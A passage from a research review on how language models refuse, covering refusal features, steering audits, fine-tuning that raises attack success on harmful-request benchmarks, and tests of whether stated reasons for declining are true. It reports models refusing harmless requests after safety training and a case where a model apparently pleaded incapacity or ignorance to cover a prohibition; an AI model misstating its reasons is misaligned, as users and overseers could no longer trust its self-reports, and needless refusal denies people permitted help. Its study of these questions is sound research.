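However, the design of the tests could have exaggerated the overlap. Both used multiple-choice questions with options A and B, so a head that helps the model choose a letter could influence either result. To find refusal heads, the researchers also used only harmful prompts that the truthfulness edit had already led the model to answer, which favors heads affected by the edit.

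### Protecting refusal during training

Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to keep safety refusals intact while they trained the model on something else. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features for refusal in the overlapping heads and discarded those also linked to hallucination. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that would have changed the remaining refusal features:

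constrained update = original update − its component in the refusal subspace

The refusal subspace contains every combination of the protected features' directions. If it were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The update would still change the model along the second axis, but not along the refusal axis.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and repeated the training with 10% harmful examples mixed in. One comparison used LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights. Another protected 100 random features per layer instead of the refusal features.

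| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject | AdvBench, harmful examples added | StrongReject, harmful examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 86.0% | 71.9% |
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
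| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Protecting the refusal features kept the model safe with no loss of accuracy on the training task. The comparison with random features shows that restricting the updates doesn't alone explain this. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B. With harmful examples added, its attack success rate on StrongReject was 3.5% when the refusal features were protected and 34.8% when random features were protected instead.

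When the training data contained no harmful examples, training with the refusal features protected raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which Llama rated the true answer highest from 34.8% to 36.5%. Training with LoRA alone lowered it to 33.2%. Changes that improve one behavior in Llama can therefore weaken the other by default, but developers can avoid at least some of the damage by explicitly protecting refusal.

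The repair protected refusals during commonsense training, but the researchers did not apply it to the truthfulness edits that had caused most of the damage, so the result does not show that truthfulness and safety are separable. Ordinary fine-tuning can harm safety even when it isn't meant to reduce hallucination. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o-mini's replies more toxic, although the model still refused most harmful requests.

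The repair also doesn't show that knowledge and safety refusals use different mechanisms. If both relied on the same refusal features, protecting those features would preserve both.

### Whether safety training makes models claim ignorance

Safety training alone made all three of Son and colleagues' models decline more trivia questions, though general damage to the models may explain part of the increase. This is the most direct evidence on whether safety training affects how often models say they don't know. Other recent studies show that safety training can cause unnecessary refusals, but they do not examine claims of ignorance separately.

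*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to harmless cues in the training data. A model that repeatedly sees a certain phrasing in harmful requests may learn to refuse harmless requests that use it too. It could also learn to refuse questions about obscure subjects if they resembled the harmful examples closely enough.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) left explicit statements of refusal out of the replies used for safety training. The resulting models refused fewer harmless requests, with no consistent loss of safety on jailbreak-style tests. This suggests that part of the spillover to harmless requests comes from learning to produce a refusal phrase. It doesn't settle whether models would also say "I don't know" less often, because a model could decline trivia questions without using the phrase it learned from safety data.

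Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, followed refusals through successive stages of training. They compared models' answers with surveys of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, the results on 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, were:

| Training stage | Questions refused | Closeness of answers to the survey average (1 = exact match) |
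|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, but the answers the model gave were no less accurate, so it probably wasn't refusing more because it had lost knowledge. However, the later stages teach much more than safety, and the last one rewards correct answers to tasks such as mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues also counted every kind of refusal, including replies such as "As an AI...", which may mean only that the model has no opinions of its own.

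*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training a model to admit ignorance can also leave it declining questions it could answer or still inventing answers to those it can't. Developers would need to measure safety refusals before and after such training to know whether it changed them.

### What a double dissociation would require

For a double dissociation between knowledge and safety refusals, researchers would have to impair each kind in turn while sparing the other, in the same model. Three further conditions would make the result convincing:

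- *A plain gap in knowledge.* The questions should ask for ordinary facts the model lacks, and the forbidden requests should be ones it could fulfil.
- *Controls for damage.* Random interventions of the same strength should leave both kinds of refusal largely intact, and the model should still answer ordinary questions correctly.
- *A check on the replies.* Someone should confirm that the model really invents an answer or complies.

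The experiments so far supply these parts:

| Experiment | Safety refusals | Other refusals or truthfulness | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan removes a safety direction | Mostly lost | Knowledge refusals preserved | Safety impaired, knowledge spared |
| Joad and colleagues remove a safety direction from Gemma | Nearly all lost | 25% to 66% of capability and unclear-request refusals lost | A partial version of the same half, without missing facts |
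| Joad and colleagues remove the direction for indeterminate requests from Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 15% lost | 51% of capability and unclear-request refusals lost | A partial version of the other half, without missing facts |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* steers Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal | Not part of the test | 77% of knowledge refusals become wrong answers | Knowledge impaired, with safety unknown |
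| Mahmoud and colleagues push Llama towards truthfulness | Mostly lost at high strength | Truthfulness improves | Neither half, but evidence of a side effect |

A double dissociation still requires an intervention that impairs knowledge refusals and spares safety refusals. Itai and colleagues found that steering along a knowledge direction also changed safety refusals, which suggests that this may be hard to do with a single direction. The intervention in the Qwen3-1.7B experiment is a practical starting point because it impaired knowledge refusals with little damage to correct answers. Researchers could test it on forbidden requests to see whether safety refusals survive. They would then have to reproduce Aaliyan's result in the same model to complete the double dissociation.

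## Whether the model uses the features that researchers can steer

Steering can make a language model say "I don't know" without showing how the model reaches that reply when given an unfamiliar name. Similarly, pressing a smoke alarm's test button sounds the alarm, but the button plays no part in detecting smoke. All three views of refusal draw on steering experiments, so it matters how often steering produces a reply through features the model doesn't normally use to produce it. The most closely examined case is a feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B.

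### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, first sorted names by what the model could recall. They took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. A lucky guess could still put an entity in the wrong group, but these labels reflect what the model doesn't know more closely than labels based on whether a film exists.

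They then passed the activations at the last token of each name through sparse autoencoders, and scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones (or the reverse, to find a known-entity feature). To find features that worked for all four types, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types, and they discarded features that were often active on ordinary text. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top known-entity feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

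Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the chat version of the model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

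Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism for recognizing names. Lindsey and colleagues later described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ferrando and colleagues also had evidence besides steering. When they edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model refused much less often. But their steering vector was about twice as long as the activation, so it could have taken the model far from any state that a real question produces.

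### Natural values and forced ones

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at the values they take on ordinary prompts. They first repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. A phrase-matching rule like the original one would have given 92% instead of 79%, so some of the "nearly 100%" probably came from the scoring.

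Next they set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions:

| Unknown-entity feature | Value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | At most 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Set to a high natural value | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to the value that steering reaches | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Setting the feature to its natural value changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so it may have had no effect. Abstention clearly rose only when the feature was set to nearly four times its highest value on any unedited question. Even then it rose by 12 points, compared with 46 in the repeated steering experiment. The two experiments used different questions, and the steering experiment followed the published method, which also steers the tokens after the name. Much of that method's effect may come from steering those later tokens.

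Setting a feature to a value that never occurs naturally could change the reply through a dormant pathway, one that can affect the output but that ordinary inputs leave inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how interventions can work this way. For example, if some later component switched on only when the feature passed 50, it would stay off for all 400 questions and switch on at 117.8. Steering would then control abstention through a component that plays no part in the model's usual refusals.

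In a different test, the known-entity feature did not account for Gemma's higher accuracy when a question uses a common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") rather than a rare one for the same thing ("BFP4F"). Common names raise the feature's value, and over 500 such pairs they improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The information that helps the model was therefore in the activation at that token but not in this feature.

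### Swapping values between matched questions

Che and Li also measured how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown entities a feature accounts for. They paired questions of the same type, such as two questions about who directed a movie, one known to the model and one not. The difference in abstention between the two groups is the *natural contrast*. They then ran three tests:

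- *Installation* copies the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one. If the model now abstains as often as it does on unknown questions, the natural value is enough to produce the behavior.
- *Removal* copies the value from the known question into the unknown one. If abstention falls, the behavior depended on the feature.
- *Downstream rescue* makes an earlier edit that reduces abstention, leaves it in place, and restores the feature to its natural value in a later layer. If abstention returns, the effect of the earlier edit passed through the feature.

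The formula for installation is:

installed fraction = (abstention on known questions after copying − ordinary abstention on known questions) / natural contrast

A result of 1 would mean that the copied value reproduces the whole contrast. As well as the two published features, the researchers tested a difference-in-means direction for known and unknown entities, which they call a *dense direction*. In Gemma, the model normally declined 45 of 148 known questions and 86 of 148 unknown ones, a contrast of 41 questions. For the dense direction, the three fractions work out as follows:

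- After installation it declined 56 known questions, which is 11 more than before. The installed fraction is 11/41, or 0.27.
- After removal it declined 61 unknown questions, which is 25 fewer. The removed fraction is 25/41, or 0.61.
- The earlier edit cut the 86 refusals to 64, a loss of 22, and restoring the direction brought them back to 66. The rescued fraction is 2/22, or 0.09.

The full results, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

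| What the researchers copied | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 [−0.10, 0.34] | 0.07 [−0.12, 0.29] | Not run |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 0.05 [−0.15, 0.24] | 0.20 [0.00, 0.39] | Not run |
| Gemma, dense direction | 0.27 [0.12, 0.42] | 0.61 [0.46, 0.77] | 0.09 [0.00, 0.23] |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense direction | 0.89 [0.84, 0.95] | 0.07 [0.02, 0.12] | 0.26 [0.12, 0.40] |
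| Pythia-70M, grammar features | 0.95 [0.92, 0.97] | 0.95 [0.91, 0.98] | 0.88 [0.81, 0.93] |

The last row shows a much simpler behavior for comparison. In a very small model, 147 features together account for nearly all of the model's preference for "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses", so a high score on all three tests is possible.

Neither published feature comes close to that. With only 148 pairs, the intervals are wide enough that each feature could play a modest role, and installing the unknown-entity feature could account for up to about a third of the contrast. But the intervals rule out either feature accounting for most of the contrast at this one token. The sizes of the edits help explain why steering and copying have such different effects. The unknown-entity feature differed by 4.6 units on average between matched questions, but the published steering shifts it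 by about 113.

### When installation and removal disagree

Installing and removing the dense direction had different effects in the two larger models. In Llama, installing it nearly reproduced the abstention rate for unknown entities, but removing it made little difference. In Gemma, removing it had a larger effect than installing it.

Either pattern can arise when a model has more than one signal for an unfamiliar name. Suppose there are two, both on for unknown entities and both off for known ones, and researchers can edit only the first:

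| How the signals combine | Known question, first signal installed | Unknown question, first signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Declines | Still declines |
| Both are needed | Still answers | Answers |

Llama's results for these two tests resemble the first row, and Gemma's resemble the second. In the rescue test, restoring one signal should achieve little if Gemma needed both and the earlier edit turned both off, which matches the 0.09. If either signal was sufficient in Llama, restoring one should have brought the refusals back, but it recovered only 0.26 of them, so the first row doesn't fully explain Llama's results. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for an edit, as they do in other ablation studies. This would make removal in Llama and rescue in both models understate the directions' contribution.

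A single number for how much a model "uses" a feature would hide these differences. A researcher who ran only the installation test would conclude that Llama's direction nearly explains its abstention, but one who ran only the removal test would conclude that the direction hardly matters.

### Two other audits

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 2 2B with simpler tests. They asked the model about invented places such as Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a probe perfectly separated invented places from real ones, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Multiplying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 had no effect on refusals. This feature was different from the one in the original steering result and came from a later layer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Adding the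 difference between average activations for invented and real entities even made the model invent answers more often.

Their headline figure is less informative. It is a cosine of 0.12 between a detection direction and a refusal direction, both built from the model's output weights for words that tend to open a reply. The detection direction favors "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" over "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The refusal direction favors "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" over "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Three words appear in both. Suppose that every word had its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the rest:

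- "I" is on the favored side both times and "The" on the other side both times. Each adds 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the product.
- "It" is on opposite sides and subtracts 0.05, leaving 0.05.
- The two directions have lengths of 0.63 and 0.71, so the cosine is 0.05 / (0.63 × 0.71) = 0.11.

The shared words alone would produce almost the published value. They could also explain why that value barely changed after instruction tuning (from 0.1197 to 0.1200), which Galeone and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining determines the geometry. Their comparison of the refusal direction with a direction computed from activations avoids the problem of shared words, and gave −0.06.

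Galeone and colleagues also describe a double dissociation between models. Gemma detects invented entities but usually answers questions about them anyway, while Llama 3.2 1B refused all such questions despite having a similarly low cosine between the two directions. But Llama still answered questions about real entities, so it must have distinguished them from invented ones. A double dissociation would also require a case in which detection fails but the model still refuses appropriately, and the comparison contains none. The comparison does show that the angle between the two directions is a poor guide to behavior, a limit that Galeone and colleagues state themselves.

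The least encouraging result for steering comes from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature there. The best one separated known from unknown entities fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, but steering it did not make refusals track ignorance any better. Ablating 200 features at once had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but when a language model checked the answers, it found that accuracy had fallen. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to none. If the features had only been suppressing answers the model had, ablating them should have produced some correct ones.

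### What a weak feature leaves open

A sparse autoencoder may split one property of the model across many features, or fail to capture part of it, so a weak result for one feature does not show that recognition as a whole has a weak effect. The alias test supports this, since the whole activation carried the benefit of the common name but the single feature did not. Gemma's dense direction also outperformed the unknown-entity feature on the same 148 pairs of questions, most clearly for removal (0.61 against 0.07). *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that a suppressed behavior can often return while the targeted features stay suppressed, mainly through information that the autoencoder does not capture.

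Dense directions can also control refusals effectively. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction while it answered questions in Polish about athletes. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73% to 0%. The pushes were about 39% and 13% of the activation's length, much smaller than adding twice its length, although they were applied at every token. Random pushes of the same size damaged the text but never produced a refusal. Brzezinka says the experiment doesn't establish that the model's internal familiarity signal contributes to its refusals. The experiment didn't copy natural values between prompts, the step that in Gemma 2 separated whether a feature can steer refusals from whether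 the model uses it.

The outcome of such a test also depends on how researchers set the feature values. Che and Li tried two ways of installing the grammar features. One added each feature's change along its own direction. The other searched for an edit that would make the autoencoder read back exactly the requested values. The second method matched the values far more closely but reproduced the behavior less well, with installation falling from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's output, so an edit can give the autoencoder the requested values and still leave the model in the wrong state. Another method might also change the scores for the entity features.

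A positive control suggests that the tests were sensitive enough to detect an effect in Gemma 2. The researchers computed a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its usual value for refusals, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points (interval 18 to 39). The removal test was less sensitive. Setting the direction to its usual value for answers lowered refusals by only 6 points, whereas ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. A low removal score at one token is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unimportant.

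### Consequences for the three views

The shared-mechanism view is the most vulnerable to this problem, because its causal evidence comes largely from adding directions to the model's activations. Joad and colleagues' directions acted like a single control knob only at full strength, so some of that uniformity may come from the strength of the steering rather than from how the model ordinarily refuses. A better test would measure the value along Son and colleagues' common direction when the model declines a question out of ignorance, then set the same value while the model processes a harmless prompt matched to a forbidden request. If the model then declined, a naturally occurring value of the shared component would be enough to cause refusal, regardless of what had produced that value.

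The strongest results for the separate-mechanisms view hold up better. Liu and colleagues copied natural activations between prompts, although a whole activation carries much more than one property. The audit also suggests a new explanation for Aaliyan's experiment, in which removing a knowledge-refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B had only weak effects. In the same model, the dense direction that Che and Li tested scored 0.89 for installation but only 0.07 for removal. The comparison is imperfect because the two directions came from different prompts and one of the edits covered a single token. Still, half of the double dissociation may be missing because Llama has several routes to "I don't know", in which case researchers would have to disrupt several of them together.

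The failed attempts at steering seem to favor the poor-connection view. Galeone and colleagues found that invention was frequent even though detection was perfect. Three of the four models whose replies Brzezinka examined never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in all of them. But the Llama result suggests a strong connection, because the natural difference in a single direction at a single token was enough to raise abstention on known entities most of the way to the level for unknown ones. Recognition and refusal are evidently well connected in some models and hardly connected in others, which fits the earlier evidence that Llama 3's developers trained specifically for this connection.

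Even where familiarity does affect whether a model declines to answer, other factors may matter too. Gemma-4-12B, the one model in Brzezinka's comparison that did decline, refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Better knowledge of cities probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the model was wrong about roughly 90% of the entities it did answer questions about. Brzezinka attributes the pattern to a policy of caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal. If that is right, some refusals that researchers count as ignorance partly reflect what the model has learned it should not attempt.

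## Whether the reason a model gives is the real one

Gemma-4-12B may decline a question about a person because it lacks the fact or because it has learned to be careful about biographies. "I don't know" would be a natural reply in both cases. Accepting that reply as an explanation means believing both that the model lacks the fact and that this is why it declined. The first can be true without the second. For example, a chatbot that knows nothing about a product and has also been told not to discuss it can truthfully say "I don't know", even though it would have declined anyway. Most research checks only whether the stated reason is true.

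### Faulty questions and the model's own limits

Ren and colleagues built a benchmark, UA-Bench, to test whether models can tell a faulty question from one that is too hard for them. A model reasons step by step about each of more than 3,500 questions, then answers or gives one of two labels. "Data Uncertain" means the question is ambiguous or leaves something out. "Model Uncertain" means the question has an answer but the model can't reach it.

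The answerable questions are olympiad mathematics and trivia that people would normally look up. The unanswerable ones come from SelfAware and from school mathematics problems with a condition removed. Nobody can say in advance which questions exceed a given model's limits, so Ren and colleagues treated "Model Uncertain" as the correct label for any answerable question the model failed.

They tested 18 models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately. All are older than today's leading models. Some of the scores, where 100 is perfect, were:

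| Model | Trivia: faulty question | Trivia: own limit | Mathematics: faulty question | Mathematics: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

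On trivia, all of these models were better at spotting a faulty question than at recognizing their own limits. The two versions of Qwen3-235B solved nearly the same share of the mathematics problems (78.9% and 80.0%), but when the reasoning version failed a problem, it almost never described that problem as beyond its abilities. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to treat problems as solvable.

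The scores are F1 scores, which combine how often a model uses a label where it belongs with how often it misuses it. For the model's own limits, the formula simplifies to:

score = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Here r is the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels as its own limit, and f is the share of unanswerable questions that it labels the same way. Suppose a model fails 100 answerable questions: it answers 60 wrongly, says 30 are beyond its own limit, and says the other 10 are faulty questions. If f is 10%, its score is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43 out of 100, even though it gave the right reason for 30 of the 40 answerable questions it declined.

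A low score can therefore mean that a model invents answers rather than that it gives false reasons for declining. Qwen3-8B's score of 4.0 implies that it admitted its own limit on at most about 4% of the trivia questions it failed. The score doesn't show how many of the other questions it answered wrongly and how many it called faulty.

Ren and colleagues read through the errors and found false reasons in both directions. One question asks which phrase someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another problem says how much chocolate Marissa makes compared with Ruiz but never gives an amount for either. Some models introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then said they couldn't work them out.

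Other "errors" are debatable. When asked "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?", a model said it lacked access to studies on the subject. Ren and colleagues count this as wrong because they think the question has no objective answer. But researchers can ask deaf people about their experience, so the model's reason seems defensible.

Training can improve the labels. Ren and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and correct labels and penalizing most other replies. The smaller model's score for recognizing its own limits rose from 7.6 to 20.7 on trivia and from 23.3 to 53.5 on mathematics, with no loss of accuracy. However, the reward depends on whether the label fits the question, not directly on whether the model reports what made it decline. A model could therefore earn the reward by learning what hard or incomplete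 problems look like.

### Noticing a problem and naming it

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had more control over the right answer because they created the defects themselves. They took questions with supporting passages that leading models answered correctly, then altered the question or the passage in one of six ways:

- *Ambiguity.* A word such as "bat" could mean two things.
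- *Contradiction.* The passage gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- *Missing information.* The passage no longer names the chief executive.
- *False premise.* The question asks about a division that the company doesn't have.
- *Wrong level of detail.* The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives only two people's salaries.
- *Opinion.* The question asks which of two paintings is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their sizes.

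Each alteration came in three strengths. Models should still answer after the mildest version. After the other two, they should decline and give the right code for the reason. Four models wrote and checked the alterations. An expert reviewed samples and accepted 93.1% of those from the single-passage test and 88.3% of those from the multi-document test.

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, counting variants, and concluded that detecting a reason to refuse and categorizing it are separate skills. GPT-4o missed a reason to decline only 4.3% of the time, but it also declined over 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it named the right category in only 54.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did well at both detecting and naming defects in single passages. It refused correctly and for the right reason 73.0% of the time, the best result on that test. With several documents,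 its figure fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%.

When models gave the wrong reason, it tended to be missing information. They used this code for 25% of all replies in the single-passage test, though it was correct for at most about a sixth of the questions. Some of these mistakes are understandable, because a fixed list of reasons can make a reasonable explanation count as wrong. For example, two salaries are not enough to calculate a city's average income, so "missing information" fairly describes the problem, but the benchmark classifies the question under level of detail. Even so, "I don't have enough information" may be a default phrase that covers several different problems.

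The two benchmarks show that models misdescribe reasons related to knowledge. Neither includes a prohibition, so they can't show whether a model claims ignorance when the real reason is a rule.

### A safety instruction for harmless questions

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this by giving models an instruction that doesn't apply. They asked three models 900 harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. In one condition, they told the models to refuse unsafe requests, answer safe ones normally, and explain briefly. Because the questions were harmless, a refusal that cited safety would give the wrong reason.

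This was rare. Depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question, 0% to 2.4% of the replies cited safety. No reply did so without the instruction, or with instructions that mentioned insufficient evidence or gave no particular reason for refusing. The full counts for the safety instruction are more revealing:

| Model and position of the instruction | Refusals without it | Refusals with it | Citing missing evidence | Citing safety | No clear reason |
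|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, before | 125 | 244 | 144 | 12 | 88 |
| InternVL3-2B, after | 125 | 218 | 137 | 12 | 69 |
| InternVL3-8B, before | 239 | 296 | 174 | 1 | 121 |
| InternVL3-8B, after | 239 | 241 | 147 | 0 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | 312 | 298 | 209 | 6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after | 312 | 291 | 175 | 22 | 94 |

InternVL3-2B declined 119 more questions with the safety instruction before the question than without it, but it cited safety in only 12 refusals. The instruction may have made the model more cautious in general, or its request for an explanation may have made the model check the image more carefully. Either way, the instruction changed the outcome, even though the model gave a reason that was true of the image in many of the added refusals. Counting only refusals that mention safety would miss this effect.

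Changing the activations had a similar result. Suresh and colleagues computed a direction from questions that each model normally refused or answered, and adding this direction to the activations produced more refusals. Between 43% and 82% of the replies that switched from an answer to a refusal cited insufficient evidence, although the image and question had not changed.

The reason could also change while the decision stayed the same. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model declined in 14% to 24% of cases, and changed either the decision or the type of refusal in 21% to 32%. Subtracting the first figure from the second for each model and instruction shows that in 5% to 9% of cases, the model declined both times but gave a different type of refusal. A language model classified the replies, so some of these differences could be labeling errors.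 If most are real, the stated reason depends partly on details of the prompt unrelated to the question. That would fit Son and colleagues' evidence that late signals help shape the reason.

### A model that pleads incapacity

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model can present a prohibition as an inability. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model in December 2025. Lee sorted the model's replies into normal answers, refusals that claim a feasible task is impossible, and statements about the model's own role. Lee calls the refusals *learned incapacity*, after learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated experiences they can't control.

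Lee's case against a real lack of information has three steps:

1. The model analyzed other businesses in detail without asking for internal documents. It judged, for example, that a start-up replacing the whole hiring process in Korea had almost no chance of success.
2. When the questions concerned its own provider, it said that it couldn't judge without internal documents.
3. It demanded these documents only for its provider, so their absence is unlikely to be the whole reason.

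This is a sensible way to test a stated reason, because a requirement that applies to only one company needs further explanation. But the questions were not well matched. Lee's main example of a normal answer is about a business's prospects in a public market, whereas some of the refused questions asked about the provider's hidden motives, such as whether it had trained the model to push users towards a paid service. The model may really have had no information about those motives.

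Lee also relies on the model's admissions. The model agreed that treating its provider differently was an obvious inconsistency from the outside. However, Lee had deliberately pressured it by pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations, and a model may agree with a persistent user whether or not the user is right. Later, the model described a fictional version of itself as a tool for manipulating humanity. It could write that without knowing its developer's aims, so its fluent account of hidden rules isn't good evidence that such rules exist.

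The model's explanations also conflicted. By Lee's account, it gave two in the same turn. One was that it was restricted from judging the legality of its own company. The other was that such a judgment wasn't forbidden, but it had no basis for one. At least one of these explanations must be wrong or incomplete, but the conversation doesn't show which.

Lee adds a mathematical model in which refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence". Lee inferred the gap between the two from the labels on the 86 turns and measured neither directly, so the curve restates those labels and can't confirm what caused the refusals.

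The conversation makes missing information less convincing as the only explanation. It can't show that training caused the pattern or that other models share it, and Lee presents it as a source of hypotheses. A stronger test would be to ask the model the same question about its provider and a competitor, in separate new conversations. The question should be answerable from public sources, such as "What are the main criticisms of this company's pricing?"

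### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules can allow a model to refuse without giving a reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude need not share its reasons for declining but "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". It also should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying it is its best.

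Under this rule, a chatbot could decline to name a chief executive without giving a reason, but it could hardly claim not to know the name. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes a broader principle that people need to be able to trust what AI systems say about themselves and about the world. This principle covers a model's stated reason for refusing, because that reason is a claim about the model itself.

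An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec also included "Do not lie" among its user-level rules, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A false "I don't know" would break that rule, but "I can't help with that" might not, because "can't" could mean either that the model is unable to help or that it isn't allowed to.

These documents describe intended behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. Finding out whether a particular model gives honest reasons requires testing it.

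### Diagnosing a single refusal

Suppose the furniture shop's standing instructions to its chatbot, called the system prompt, forbid it to name other retailers. A customer asks which company sells the Billy bookcase. The answer, IKEA, is harmless and well known, but the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, I don't have that information."

The reply may be true if the model never learned the answer. It may be a false account of the ban. Or the model may treat the question as one for the shop's product database, which it can't reach in this conversation. A developer who controls the system prompt can run four tests:

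| Test | If it is ignorance | If it is prohibition | If it is inability | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the instruction | Still declines, or guesses | Names IKEA | Still declines until it has the database | A lucky guess, or a ban learned in training |
| Offer four options | Picks the right one about a quarter of the time | Picks IKEA, or declines again | Guesses, or says it needs the database | The options may prompt recognition, or the ban may cover them |
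| Ask many times | Declines, or gives varying answers | Declines, with IKEA slipping out occasionally | Keeps citing the missing database, or invents a result | A model can repeat the same error, and slips may be rare |
| Probe the activations | The answer can't be recovered | The answer can be recovered | The answer can't be recovered if it exists only in the database | The probe may learn the answer from the question |

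Lifting the instruction is the most direct test because it removes the suspected cause. But it also changes the rest of the prompt, and Suresh and colleagues' results show that even moving an instruction can change a reply. A better comparison replaces the ban with one of the same length on a different subject, such as naming paint manufacturers. It also helps to ask about a bookcase that IKEA doesn't sell. If the model answers "IKEA" there too, it is probably naming the best-known furniture company, and its correct answer about Billy is weak evidence that it knew who makes that bookcase.

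Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows, since recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. They can also hide knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the scores for the two letters were at chance even though the model's activations still contained the withheld answer. Chance performance with the ban in place therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't know the answer.

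Repeated sampling works when the ban is leaky, as with the censored models that sometimes stated facts they usually withheld. If each reply has a probability p of revealing the answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

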